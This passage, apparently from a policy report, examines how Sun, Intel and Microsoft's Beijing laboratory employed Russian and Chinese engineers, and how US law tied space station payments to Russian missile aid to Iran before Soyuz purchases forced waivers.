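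Babayan's group had shown its latest processor design to Sun's co-founder Bill Joy in 1990. Legal barriers and the Soviet collapse slowed the talks that followed. In March 1992 Sun set up the Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies, named after Sun's processor design, and contracted about 50 of the engineers to do research. That September it signed up 33 people in Moscow, St. Petersburg and Novosibirsk to write compilers, the programs that turn software into instructions a processor can run. AT&T and Corning Glass had also signed contracts with former Soviet researchers, but *Sun's Russians*, in the Los Angeles Times, described Sun's arrangement as the most ambitious so far.

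Sun would not reveal what it paid. Tech Monitor reported that the team earned only about what it had before the Soviet Union collapsed. David Ditzel, Sun's director of advanced systems, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Taps Russians for Computing Talent* that the company paid well enough to keep the team together but did not want to pay out of proportion to local standards. He also admitted that Sun might not have been able to afford the same team at Western salaries. Sun therefore had a commercial reason to want the engineers to stay in Russia, as Western governments did.

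Halfhill (1992) reports in *Sun Expands Alliance With Russian Computer Scientists* that the compiler writers worked under exclusive contracts, on projects meant to last 12 to 18 months. Exclusive contracts address a weakness of the ISTC's grants, which left scientists free to take other clients in their remaining hours. But exclusivity can't have covered everyone for long, because the 50 researchers hired in March were not full-time Sun employees, and Babayan's team later worked for Avant!, another American company.

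American export controls limited what Sun could share. Sun could not give the Russians any workstation more powerful than a Sparcstation 1+, and unless the rules changed, the Russians would not be allowed to buy the finished software they were helping to write. Sometimes they sent Sun software information that Sun could not legally send back. The rules were a precaution against Russia itself benefiting, but they also made the work less useful to the Russians. Peter Wolcott, an American expert on Russian computing, doubted that such deals would do much for the country's computer industry if its engineers were only doing "yardwork".

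Babayan said that without Sun "our teams would be destroyed in a short period of time". He said this at a press conference with his sponsor beside him, but he was probably right, because orders for his machines had dried up. Sun's money kept the team together, so its members did not have to look for work, possibly abroad, and Russia did not lose its best designers of military computers.

None of the accounts of the team mentions work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea, or offers from them, so it is hard to credit Sun with keeping the engineers away from those countries. At least one leading Elbrus designer, Vladimir Pentkovski, went to California instead. He emigrated in the early 1990s, joined Intel and led the team that developed the architecture of its Pentium III processor. For engineers this good, the most likely alternative to working for Sun in Moscow may have been moving to the United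 States to work for an American company there.

### From Sun to Intel

In the late 1990s Tech Monitor reported that Babayan's team was also designing a processor of its own, the E2k, which was supposed to run software written for Intel's chips and outperform anything Intel could offer. Part of the money came from the team's work for Avant! and Sun, so Western companies were helping to pay for a Russian processor, perhaps without meaning to. Knowledge also went the other way. Ditzel left Sun to run Transmeta, an American start-up said to be using the same technique of translating one processor's instructions into another's.

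Babayan needed as much as $60 million to build a prototype. In May 2004 the chip was apparently still not ready for manufacture, and Intel hired much of the team. An Intel spokesman confirmed the hiring of about 500 engineers and related staff (Hachman, 2004, *Intel Hires Elbrus Microprocessor Design Team*). They came from MCST, as the Moscow center was now called, and from a related company, Unipro. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported about 600 hires, which brought Intel's Russian workforce to roughly 1,000. Babayan said salaries would rise significantly.

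"Instead of outsourcing them, we hired them," Intel's spokesman said. For a government worried about foreign clients, this was an improvement, because an employer has more say than a customer over what other work people take on. But Intel only took a license to MCST's intellectual property, so MCST remained free to use the designs too.

### MCST and the Russian military

MCST survived. It began supplying samples of a new chip compatible with Sun's SPARC design in March 2004, and in 2023 the Carnegie Endowment found that it was still using SPARC alongside its own Elbrus design. Hachman listed Alexander Kim among the designers who moved to Intel, but Kim was MCST's chief executive in January 2022, so either Hachman was wrong or Kim went back.

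In 2018 the Russian Defense Ministry bought more than 500 workstations with Elbrus processors, according to Defense News' *Russian microchip maker eyes Taiwan exit in response to sanctions*. The deal was worth over 400 million rubles, or more than $6 million, when MCST's revenue was about $25 million a year, though some of the money presumably went to whoever assembled the computers. In October 2020 the ministry invited bids for another 191 million rubles' worth of workstations. Defense News does not connect Elbrus chips with any particular weapon, but it names a different company, Angstrem, as a maker of chips for weapons.

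Sun deserves some of the credit or blame for this. It paid the team through the worst years of the Russian economy and gave it a processor design that MCST was still using three decades later. How much difference this made depends on whether the Russian government would otherwise have found the money to rebuild such a team later. It might have tried, because it badly wanted computers without foreign processors, but the engineers would have spent ten years doing something else.

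MCST designed its processors but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make nearly all of them. TSMC stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States imposed sanctions on MCST that September. In Interfax's *Elbrus processors developer preparing to transfer production to Zelenograd's Mikron from Taiwan* (2022), an MCST manager describes talks with Mikron, a factory near Moscow. Chips with smaller features are faster and more efficient. People in the industry expected Mikron to manage features of 90 nanometers at best, while TSMC had been making MCST's chips at 28.

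The Russian minister responsible said that manufacturers had built 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems on Russian-designed chips in 2022, and would have built many more if they had received the processors they ordered. Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering 'Russian' Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022) adds that he hoped to make processors in Russia by 2028. The state company Rostec later announced a small computer with an Elbrus chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmaker unveils Raspberry Pi competitor* notes that TSMC no longer made the chip. Western governments had leverage over MCST because it depended on a foreign factory, not because its engineers had once worked for Western employers.

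### Intel in Sarov

Intel also had an office in the closed nuclear city of Sarov, which was much closer to what Western governments meant by civilian jobs for weapons scientists. Sarov's weapons manufacturing plant was closing, leaving thousands of people out of work, according to *New Opportunities for Russia's Closed Cities*, from NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers. NTI put more than $2 million into the city, half of it toward a technology park outside the fence, where foreigners would not need permission to visit.

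Intel moved more than 100 specialists from the closed city of Sarov to the park, in the nearby settlement of Satis. Staff said one reason was that American colleagues had difficulty getting into Sarov, according to Evertiq's *Intel opens R&D Centre in Russia*. The new building cost about $15 million and had 190 employees, according to Evertiq's *Intel moves development unit in Russia*. Intel alone therefore employed about half as many people as the Nuclear Cities Initiative had in its first two years, probably in better jobs.

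It's not clear how many of the 190 had worked on weapons. Writing software suited Sarov because the work needed mathematicians and little equipment. (Metro's *Bomb makers find new jobs* says the city's residents make computer chips for Intel, but Evertiq describes a software unit.) Yuri Yudin, a former weapons scientist who ran a science center in Sarov, told Metro that the city had specialists in mathematics and computers but that "they're not entrepreneurs". An employer like Intel could hire them without their having to find customers, which many of the projects that government programs tried to turn into businesses had failed to do.

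Intel later decided to close the center and concentrate its staff in Nizhny Novgorod, the regional capital. EWDN's *Sarov technopark* attributes the decision to the high cost of running a small office and to foreigners' continuing trouble getting access, which the technology park was supposed to have solved. The closure was a sensible saving for Intel, which had never promised to keep weapons specialists employed in Sarov. Officials running a government program would have had to consider what would happen to the people who couldn't or wouldn't move.

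### Intel's departure in 2022

In April 2022 Intel announced it was suspending all business operations in Russia, where it had 1,200 employees. They had worked on software tools, mathematical libraries and the 5G telephone standard (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Suspends All Operations in Russia*). The number of employees had fallen to 788 by the start of 2023 and to one in 2024, a director looking after what remained (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Russia reports zero revenue in 2023*). Intel sold its Nizhny Novgorod center in January 2024 (Mind.ua, *Intel sells its largest centre in Russia, condemning the war*).

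The Associated Press reported that as many as 70,000 technology workers had fled Russia within weeks of the invasion, a figure Lee repeats in *Intel suspends all operations in Russia "effective immediately"*. Intel said it would support its staff, but it is unknown where most of them ended up. Those who stayed in Russia could take what they had learned to Russian companies.

If Intel or Sun had left this way in 1995, hundreds of people with recent experience of Soviet military computing would have lost their income at once. By 2022 few of Intel's engineers can have had such experience, and Babayan turned 89 that year. Corporate hiring lasted until most of the original danger had passed, which no government grant program in Russia did. That it lasted so long was luck as much as anything, because either company could have left whenever its business changed.

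### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft founded its Beijing research laboratory in 1998 and renamed it Microsoft Research Asia in 2001, according to the company's chronology. Weise (2024) recounts in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* that Bill Gates described China as having a "deep pool of intellectual talent" and that the company hired hundreds of researchers there. They did pioneering work on speech and on image and face recognition. The laboratory was unusually important for one outside the United States. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that 42 of 62 major AI laboratories were outside the United States but that 68 percent of the staff were inside it.

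Sun had hired people who already knew how to build military supercomputers, while Microsoft mostly hired people early in their careers and taught them, or let them teach each other, how to do AI research. Microsoft's researchers published their best results openly, so there was little reason to worry that they would sell secrets to Iran. The question in China was how much Chinese companies and security services gained from people an American company had trained.

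Matt Sheehan's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019) follows the four researchers who wrote a single paper at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The paper, known as ResNet, came out in 2015 and showed how to train neural networks with many more layers than before. By July 2019 it had more than 25,000 citations, the most of any paper in any academic field over those five years. All four researchers had studied at universities in China, including Hong Kong, and by 2019 they had all left Microsoft. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company. The US government later restricted exports to Megvii by adding it to the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren helped to found Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing.

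Three of the four therefore ended up at Chinese companies, though four people are too few to generalize from. MacroPolo's *The Talent* gives a slightly broader count, covering doctoral students at Chinese universities whom Microsoft Research Asia helped to fund in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of them later worked overseas. That figure may overstate the gain to the United States, because "overseas" could mean anywhere outside China and the count includes anyone who went abroad for a while and came back.

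China's gain is clearer from the careers of the laboratory's prominent alumni. By 2019 former members included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the head of technology strategy at ByteDance. Others are now senior leaders at SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. Chinese journalists have compared the laboratory to Whampoa, the military academy that trained commanders for both sides of the Chinese civil war.

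### Excluding students with military ties

Microsoft did put some limits on whom it trained. In 2022 news leaked that the Beijing laboratory no longer took interns from Chinese universities on the Entity List, including seven with close ties to the defense industry. A former employee said the rule had existed for years, according to *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, published in political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

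One student at a listed university replied anonymously online that it hardly mattered, because more of the university's graduates went to Huawei than anywhere else, followed by military units and state-owned companies, and none of these employers cared about the American list. Turning these students away makes sense if the aim is to avoid helping the Chinese military, but they are exactly the people to hire if the aim is to draw people out of weapons work, as it was at the ISTC.

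### Moving the researchers out

As relations between the United States and China got worse, Microsoft tried to move some of its top staff out of China. In June 2023 it was seeking visas to bring AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, a plan that could affect 20 to 40 staff, according to *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada* (2023), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. In 2024 it offered 1,000 top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Reuters' sources said only about a third accepted.

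Many of the senior engineers who turned Microsoft down went to Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do research at the highest level and stay near their families. The same reluctance to emigrate had helped Western programs in Russia in the 1990s, but it hurt Microsoft in China because engineers could find excellent jobs locally. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment saw signs that a growing share of talented Chinese AI researchers were staying in China.

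Microsoft considered closing the Beijing laboratory but kept it, and opened others in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. The Singapore laboratory had been running for a year by September 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). Elsewhere in China, Microsoft has shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it closed a Shanghai laboratory for AI and connected devices in early 2025.

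The engineers who remain can't get the most advanced chips and AI models, because American export controls apply to them too. Babayan's team was similarly limited to permitted workstations, but Babayan had no better option in Moscow. For a Chinese researcher, these restrictions are one more reason to prefer a Chinese employer.

### Whether Microsoft should have been there

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* argues that Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and passed on knowledge that strengthened China's military and surveillance. The careers of the laboratory's alumni support the claim about training. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), by contrast, urges Washington not to pressure American companies that produce in China for the Chinese market. This is only a partial answer, because a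 company can sell in China without running a research laboratory there. Ding has defended the laboratory more directly, saying that American security benefits from access to research networks like this one and that some leakage comes with that access.

Sheehan thought China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory. He was much less sure what would have happened if the US government had forced it to close in 2012. The ResNet researchers might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, to Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013, or to a military laboratory that would have kept the work secret.

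Closing Microsoft's laboratory in China would have set the country back most in the early years, when people could not learn the same things anywhere else in China. Hardly anyone in Washington was worried about Chinese AI then. Many people are now, but the laboratory's former staff run rival laboratories and can train the next generation themselves. Closing it today would probably send most of the remaining researchers to those rivals, and Microsoft would no longer be able to see what they are doing.

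## Making payments depend on conduct: Russian missile aid to Iran

The US Congress made some space station payments depend on what Russia sold abroad, a kind of condition that Sun, Intel and Microsoft did not attach to their engineers' pay. In March 2000, after three years of reports that Russian organizations were helping Iran build missiles, Congress barred most new station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop this help, which no president ever did.

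### What Russian organizations supplied

Iran came out of its war with Iraq in 1988 badly outgunned in missiles, and turned to North Korea. It reportedly helped pay for the Nodong, a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometers, and in 1993 North Korea reportedly agreed to sell it up to 150 of them. *Russian Missile Technology and Nuclear Reactor Transfers to Iran*, a Congressional Research Service report (Goldman, Katzman and colleagues, 1998), says the United States talked North Korea out of delivering them. Iran then looked more widely for help with its own missiles, including the Shahab-3, which was based on the Nodong. It wanted Russia to supply what it could not make itself, such as guidance systems, engines and advanced materials.

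Israel gave the first official warning in January 1997, when it sent a delegation to tell the White House and Congress that Iran was getting this help from Russian companies and institutes. American intelligence reportedly agreed. On February 6 Vice President Gore warned Prime Minister Chernomyrdin about parts and technology from the SS-4, a retired Soviet missile with a longer range than the Nodong. Over the next few months the press reported that the aid also included special steels, gyroscopes, wind tunnel facilities, laser equipment and machine tools.

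Wehling and Parrish (1998) sorted the reported transfers by what had become of them. These are some of their entries:

| Status in August 1998 | Reported transfer | Russian organizations named |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | 21 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy | MOSO, Europalace 2000 |
| Intercepted | Composite material for missile warheads | Grafit |
| Cancelled | Turbopumps for the SS-4's engine | An engine maker in Samara |
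| Suspended | Training of Iranian students in missile design | Baltic State Technical University, Moscow Aviation Institute |
| Suspended | Missile specialists traveling to Iran on false papers | Komintern plant, Tikhomirov Institute |
| Alleged | Missile guidance parts | Polyus |
| Alleged | 620 kilograms of special alloys and foils | Inor |

The full list is a poor guide to how much Iran received. Half of its 14 entries were only allegations, and Wehling and Parrish warned that many reports relied on unnamed American or Israeli intelligence officials, who may have had political motives. The best-documented cases are ones that somebody stopped, such as a truckload of steel seized at a border, because successful deliveries usually leave no record.

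Russian officials' admissions are better evidence, since they had good reason to deny the trade. In January 1998 Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, said that 11 of the 13 cases raised by the Americans had nothing to do with banned technology. He conceded that the other two could look like attempted transfers, and said Russia had stopped them. A year later First Deputy Prime Minister Yuri Maslyukov went further and said that some of the American cases had "turned out to be true", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Entities for Iranian Dealings*.

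### How much the help mattered

In 1997, George Tenet told senators that Iran would probably have missiles able to reach Israel and Saudi Arabia in less than ten years. Giving the CIA's view on January 28, 1998, he said Iran could have them "much sooner", because of technology from Russian companies and Iran's own advances (Tenet 1998, *Hearing on Current and Projected National Security Threats*).

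In July the Rumsfeld Commission, a panel of nine former officials and experts led by the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, was more alarmed. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) concluded unanimously that Russian assistance had "greatly accelerated" Iran's program. The commission estimated that Iran could demonstrate a missile of intercontinental range within five years of deciding to build one. It also thought Iran might test the Shahab-3 at any time, and Iran did so a week later, on July 22.

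The test made the commission look right, but the general alarm was exaggerated. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service noted that the Shahab-3 had developed more slowly than analysts expected in 1998, and that Iran had still not deployed it in large numbers. The analysts may have overestimated the Russian help, or some of it may have stopped.

Most experts regarded Iran's Shahab-3 missile as a North Korean Nodong with few changes, if any. Robert Gallucci, the American envoy on the issue, also thought North Korea had helped Iran substantially, but he considered Russian help extremely important in shortening the time Iran needed (Speier, Gallucci and colleagues, in *Iran-Russia Missile Cooperation*). North Korea seems to have supplied the basic missile, while the Russians helped Iran learn to make and improve it.

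Nobody established whether the Russian government approved of the missile aid. Katzman wrote in *Iran's Long Range Missile Capabilities*, a working paper for the Rumsfeld Commission, that the government had "possibly" given tacit approval. Newspapers reported that the Federal Security Service had helped recruit missile scientists for Iran. But in November 1997 Russia expelled an Iranian diplomat for trying to buy missile engine blueprints. Viktor Mizin, the Russian arms control specialist who had ranked missile firms by risk, blamed defense firms that were short of cash.

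The answer matters in designing a condition, because a threat to withhold money may persuade a government that tolerates such sales to stop them, but it does not give a weak government the honest customs officers it needs to do so.

### Sanctions threatened and imposed

In August 1997 the two governments set up a special channel between Koptev and the American diplomat Frank Wisner. Gallucci judged the results by whether Russia improved its export controls and whether the Americans saw less help going to Iran. He found steady progress on both for a year.

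The main new control was a "catch-all" decree that Chernomyrdin issued on January 22, 1998, reportedly after a phone call from Gore. It required exporters to get government approval for anything they had grounds to believe might be used in weapons of mass destruction or missiles, even if it was not on a control list. Soon afterward, according to the Russian Space Agency, the education ministry told universities to stop training Iranians in missile technology, and several firms ended their Iranian contracts. About a dozen cases had been under discussion in mid-1997, and Gallucci said the number slowly fell.

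Congress wanted more. Existing American law required sanctions for missile sales only if the president made a formal determination, which he did not have to do. The law also exempted most exporters in countries that had joined the MTCR. Washington had spent two years persuading Russia to join, and Russia's membership then shielded most Russian exporters from American missile sanctions.

The Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act would have closed both gaps. It would have required the president to name every foreign person or firm linked by "credible information" to missile transfers to Iran. He would then have had to sanction them unless he could rebut the information or justify a waiver on national security grounds. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 4 and the House 392 to 22.

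President Clinton vetoed the bill on June 23, 1998. In his statement (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998), he objected to its "inflexible and indiscriminate criteria" and argued that fighting proliferation worked best as a cooperative effort. His adviser on the former Soviet Union, Stephen Sestanovich, had told senators that sanctions would be "profoundly counterproductive", as Goldman and colleagues record.

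The votes were large enough to override the veto, so the administration needed to show Congress that it was acting. On July 15 Russia announced that it was investigating nine organizations, and the White House said the same day that it would penalize those involved. The House postponed the override vote it had planned for July 17 and never held it. On July 28 Clinton signed an executive order that made sanctions easier to impose. According to Diamond's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*, officials no longer had to show that an exporter knew what its products were for, and they could punish attempts as well as completed transfers.

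The United States used the order and other laws to cut off aid, contracts and most trade with seven of the nine: Baltic State Technical University, Europalace 2000, Glavkosmos, Grafit, Inor, MOSO and Polyus. The State Department said it left out the Tikhomirov Institute and the Komintern plant because it had no information about them. Wehling and Parrish list these two as the firms that sent specialists to Iran on false papers. The Federal Security Service admitted that year that two firms had done this, so the sanctions did not cover one of the best-documented transfers of expertise.

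Progress stopped later in 1998. Gallucci reported that some old cases continued, new ones had appeared, and Russia had prosecuted none of the nine organizations. On January 12, 1999, the United States penalized three more institutes. It accused the Moscow Aviation Institute of helping with missiles, and Mendeleyev University and NIKIET, a reactor design institute, of helping with nuclear weapons. The White House's *Trade Penalties Against Three Russian Entities* (1999) stressed that the measures did not apply to the Russian government. Yevgeny Primakov, by then prime minister, called them "counterproductive".

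The threat of a law seems to have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. Diamond notes that each new Russian decree in the first half of 1998 came just before Congress was due to act on the bill. Once an override vote was no longer expected, Russia did little more. But the ruble also collapsed that August, which made any foreign customer more attractive, and Yeltsin replaced Chernomyrdin and then his successor within six months. Primakov, who took over in the autumn, had long favored cooperation with Iran. The timing is consistent with these explanations as well as with the view that congressional pressure worked.

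### Section 6 of the Iran Nonproliferation Act

Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, had sponsored the vetoed bill. In May 1999 he introduced a milder one, which both chambers passed unanimously and Clinton signed on March 14, 2000, as the *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* (INA). Most of the act dealt with individual exporters. The president had to report to Congress every six months on anyone credibly linked to weapons-related transfers to Iran. He could then impose sanctions or explain to Congress why he had not.

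Section 6 dealt with the space station. James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House Science Committee, said it was there because of reports that organizations under the Russian Space Agency were violating the MTCR. An American official who wanted to pay Russia for station work had to go through these steps:

1. Decide whether the payment was "extraordinary". It was if Russia had ever promised to do the work at its own expense, or if no agreement in force on January 1, 1999 required the payment. This covered goods and services for human spaceflight as well as work on the station, and payment in kind as well as cash.
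2. Check who would receive it. The ban covered the Russian Space Agency, every organization under its control, and the rest of the Russian government. An organization that had once belonged to the agency still counted after leaving it, so Russia could not escape the ban by reorganizing.
3. Obtain three findings from the president in the same fiscal year. Russia's policy had to be to oppose the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles to Iran. The government, including its police and intelligence agencies, had to show a sustained commitment to finding and preventing transfers. And neither the space agency nor any organization under it could have made a reportable transfer to Iran in the previous year.
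4. Wait while the president gave Congress at least five days' notice and a written justification.

A transfer did not count against the agency's one-year record if the president determined that Russia had imposed "meaningful penalties" on the offender. Russia could therefore clear the agency's record by punishing the factory responsible, which Gallucci said it had failed to do.

Congress allowed three exceptions. NASA could pay to prevent the "imminent" death or serious injury of people aboard the station. It could pay for building, launching and maintaining the Service Module, Zvezda, although "maintenance" meant only essential work that NASA could not do itself or replace. It could also spend up to $14 million on a pressure dome and docking hardware. The last two exceptions applied only if the recipient itself had a clean record and the United States got fair value for its money.

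Clinton used the $14 million exception that June (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on a Payment*, 2000). The money was for Russian hardware for NASA's backup control module and a planned American propulsion module, both of which were meant to make NASA less dependent on Russia.

When Congress amended the law in late 2005 to let NASA buy from Russia again, that was the only exception anyone had used, and no president had made the three findings.

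### Why the findings were so hard to make

A reportable transfer by any one of the Russian Space Agency's 104 facilities could make the whole group fail the test. Suppose each facility had a 1 percent chance of making such a transfer in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did would be 0.99 to the 104th power, or about 35 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance, the figure would be about 12 percent. These rates are invented, but they show how the group could fail in most years even if very few of its facilities made such transfers.

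A rule like this gives the head of the agency a reason to watch every factory, but the manager of a single factory has much less reason to refuse an Iranian order, because someone else's sale may block the money anyway.

The findings also had to cover far more than rockets. Even if Koptev had policed every missile plant perfectly, the president could not have certified Russia while its government was letting an institute under another ministry sell nuclear equipment, for example.

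The executive branch was also slow to carry out the law. In October 2000 Gilman complained, in a statement carried by SpaceNews, that officials had waited two months to ask the CIA for information for their first report and had assigned nobody to the work full-time. Gilman was defending his own law against a Democratic administration a month before an election, but the first report had been due in June.

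### Whether the condition changed Russian conduct

Russia did tighten its export controls. In 2003 a State Department official told Congress that Russia had updated seven lists of controlled goods and extended its laws to intangible transfers, such as technical advice. It had also set up an export control commission in January 2001 and given its export control department power to enforce the rules in July 2002. The official credited some of these improvements to cooperation with the United States and did not attribute them directly to the INA. Russia's catch-all decree of 1998 and its export control law of 1999 both came before the INA.

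The strongest argument for Section 6 concerns its effect on the Russian Space Agency. Supporters said it gave the agency a financial reason to argue for restraint within the Russian government, and the State Department reported that Koptev had introduced significant security controls at many of the agency's organizations. Such controls would be expected if the condition had worked, but Koptev had been negotiating with the Americans about Iran since 1997, and the agency had reported cancelled contracts two years before the law passed.

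The evidence on actual transfers is worse. The CIA reported that in 2003 Russian entities were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran, India and China, and it called lax enforcement "a serious concern". That is a serious failure for a law meant to stop the trade. But it doesn't quite show that Section 6 had no effect on the space agency, because the CIA referred only to "Russian entities", some of which may have belonged to other ministries.

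*Reevaluating the Process* (Rosenow and Whiting, 2005) is a Harvard study written for NASA's space station office. It found that most of those who judged the law's effect on Iran's nuclear ambitions thought the law had failed. The political scientist Graham Allison told Rosenow and Whiting that it had been "limitedly effective except against the ISS". Most of the people they interviewed about the station worked for NASA, which wanted relief from the law, so the study deserves less weight on Iran than on the law's costs.

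NASA's lawyers in Houston estimated that they spent almost all their time preparing applications to make payments. NASA also lost some of the savings from Russian suppliers, since Boeing often charged two or three times as much for comparable work. A few people at NASA headquarters saw an advantage in the payment rules, because the agency now checked Russian budgets more closely and pressed Russia to keep its existing promises.

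### Punishing the party that controls the conduct

Section 6 withheld money from the Russian Space Agency to change the behavior of the whole Russian government. The agency had at least partial control over its own factories, but no authority over the atomic ministry, the Ministry of Defense or the Federal Security Service. Critics of the law told Congress that the atomic and defense ministries had also made transfers to Iran, without being penalized.

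The atomic ministry had signed an $800 million contract in 1995 to finish a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr in Iran. That is about what NASA paid Russia for all its space station work from 1994 to 1998. American officials did not expect Iran to take bomb material from the reactor, but they feared that the training and contacts would give cover to a weapons program. To stop, the ministry would have had to give up a large contract so that NASA could pay a different agency.

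Rosenow and Whiting point out that the law did not affect American contracts made through the Defense and Energy departments. Washington had good reason to spare them, since much of that money went to securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Cutting it would have pressured a more relevant ministry but also left warheads and nuclear material less safe.

Mizin described a similar split among Russian officials. Some wrote the country's nonproliferation policy, agreed broadly with the Americans and signed "all kinds of papers". Others regarded export controls as an American trick to push Russia out of the arms market, and undermined what their colleagues had signed. This may explain why Russia's rules improved faster than its behavior. American negotiators mostly dealt with people who could issue decrees, but the factories and security services decided whether to carry them out.

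Koptev, the head of the space agency, was a partial exception because he was also Russia's special representative on nonproliferation, as Clinton noted when he signed the INA (Clinton, 2000, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He therefore had a voice in export policy as well as a reason to want NASA's money, but he could only argue with the other ministries.

### Targeted and blanket conditions

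The American measures differed in whom they punished and in what happened if the president did nothing:

| Measure | Who would lose something | If the president did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sanctions laws before 1998 | The exporter | No penalty |
| Bill vetoed in 1998 | The exporter | He would be breaking the law unless he rebutted the evidence or issued a waiver |
| Executive order of July 1998 | The exporter | No penalty |
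| INA, rules on exporters | The exporter | No penalty, but he had to explain this to Congress |
| INA, Section 6 | The space agency and all its organizations | The payments stayed blocked |

Penalties on individual exporters are fairer and do less harm to the rest of the relationship. Congress had taken the same approach when it restricted which institutes could receive IPP money. But officials must first identify the exporter responsible, and the penalty has little effect on an exporter with nothing to lose. Mizin had classed Polyus among the firms with no foreign partners. A ban on American trade does little harm to such a firm, though it may deter others that hope for American business.

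Blanket penalties are harder to ignore than narrow ones. Goldman and colleagues judged that trade with the United States mattered far more to Russia than trade with Iran, and that Western-backed lending through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund far exceeded Russia's nuclear earnings from Iran. Threatening all of this trade and lending would have put far more at stake for Russia than Iran could pay. But Moscow could see that Clinton was unlikely to carry out such a threat, because he also wanted Russia's economic reforms to succeed and its parliament to approve an arms reduction treaty.

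Section 6 solved part of this problem by making the ban automatic. A president who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia could decline to impose sanctions on an exporter, but the payments stayed blocked unless the president made the three findings. However, the condition could not reward partial progress. Payments to the Russian Space Agency would have stayed blocked even if it had introduced strict controls at most of its plants.

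Putting the condition on the whole agency was probably still the right choice for missile factories. A penalty on a single plant might only move the sale to another plant, but the head of the agency could try to stop sales from both. Congress could have made the money depend only on the agency's own record, given it credit for catching and punishing offenders, and used a separate penalty for nuclear sales. Koptev would then have had a realistic chance of earning the payments.

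## Limiting dependence on the included partner: Soyuz seats and RD-180 engines

The ban in Section 6 lasted only until NASA needed to buy Russian help. By 2005 Russia's Soyuz capsules were the only craft that could bring a crew home from the space station in an emergency, so Congress let NASA buy seats on them, even though Russia had not met the law's conditions. NASA spent about $4 billion on seats over the next 15 years, five times what it had paid Russia for station work between 1994 and 1998. The US Air Force was also launching many of its most important satellites on a rocket with a Russian engine, the RD-180. Russia had needed American money and launch licenses in 1993, but now the United States needed seats and engines that only Russia was selling.

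### How the free seats ran out

NASA first got its seats by barter. In the 1996 Balance Agreement, Russia promised 11 Soyuz craft to carry the station's crews and serve as lifeboats, in return for services from NASA. The INA did not prohibit this, since it allowed payments under agreements already in force at the start of 1999. Smith and Squassoni (2005), in *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*, note that the last of the 11 took off in October 2005 and was due back in April 2006. After that, Russia could sell the seats to anyone, and its officials had repeatedly said that NASA would get no more for free.

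A Soyuz could stay docked for six months as a lifeboat, which the space shuttle could not do because it ran short of power. NASA had planned its own lifeboat, the Crew Return Vehicle, because it had promised its partners emergency places for four people. President George W. Bush cancelled it in 2001, when the station was running far over budget, and a successor called the Orbital Space Plane was also cancelled.

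On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. NASA grounded the other shuttles until July 2005, and Soyuz carried every station crew in the meantime. In January 2004 President Bush ordered NASA to retire the shuttles in 2010, although their replacement was not due until 2014. His plan relied on Russia to fly American astronauts for those four years, but American law prohibited paying Russia to do it.

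Henry Sokolski, who ran a research group on weapons proliferation, had no sympathy for NASA. "There was plenty of warning on this," he told SpaceNews in early 2005. He was right about the Crew Return Vehicle, the space station's planned lifeboat. Nobody foresaw the loss of Columbia, but Bush cancelled the lifeboat a year after the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA) became law, when officials could already estimate when the free Soyuz seats would end.

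### Three waivers

In July 2005 the Bush administration asked Congress to drop the part of Section 6 that barred new purchases. The Congressional Research Service listed other options. NASA could buy the Soyuz designs and build the capsules in the United States, arrange another barter, or keep its astronauts off the station except when a shuttle was there. Officials could also decide that the law did not cover Energia, the company that made the Soyuz. Most of these options were too slow, too expensive or too politically awkward.

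Some in Congress worried that Russia would charge exorbitant prices as the only seller, and others worried that NASA would lose the motivation to build a replacement if it could buy seats. Congress therefore set a time limit. NASA could buy Russian goods and services for the station, but Russia had to deliver them by January 1, 2012, and the president had to report on every Russian organization that received money.

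Congress granted this exception even though it knew Russia had not earned it. The findings of the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* cited the CIA's report on continuing Russian missile sales. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who had helped draft Section 6, said that its strategy "has not worked". He blamed two administrations for threatening Russia without also offering it a reward for giving up its business with Iran.

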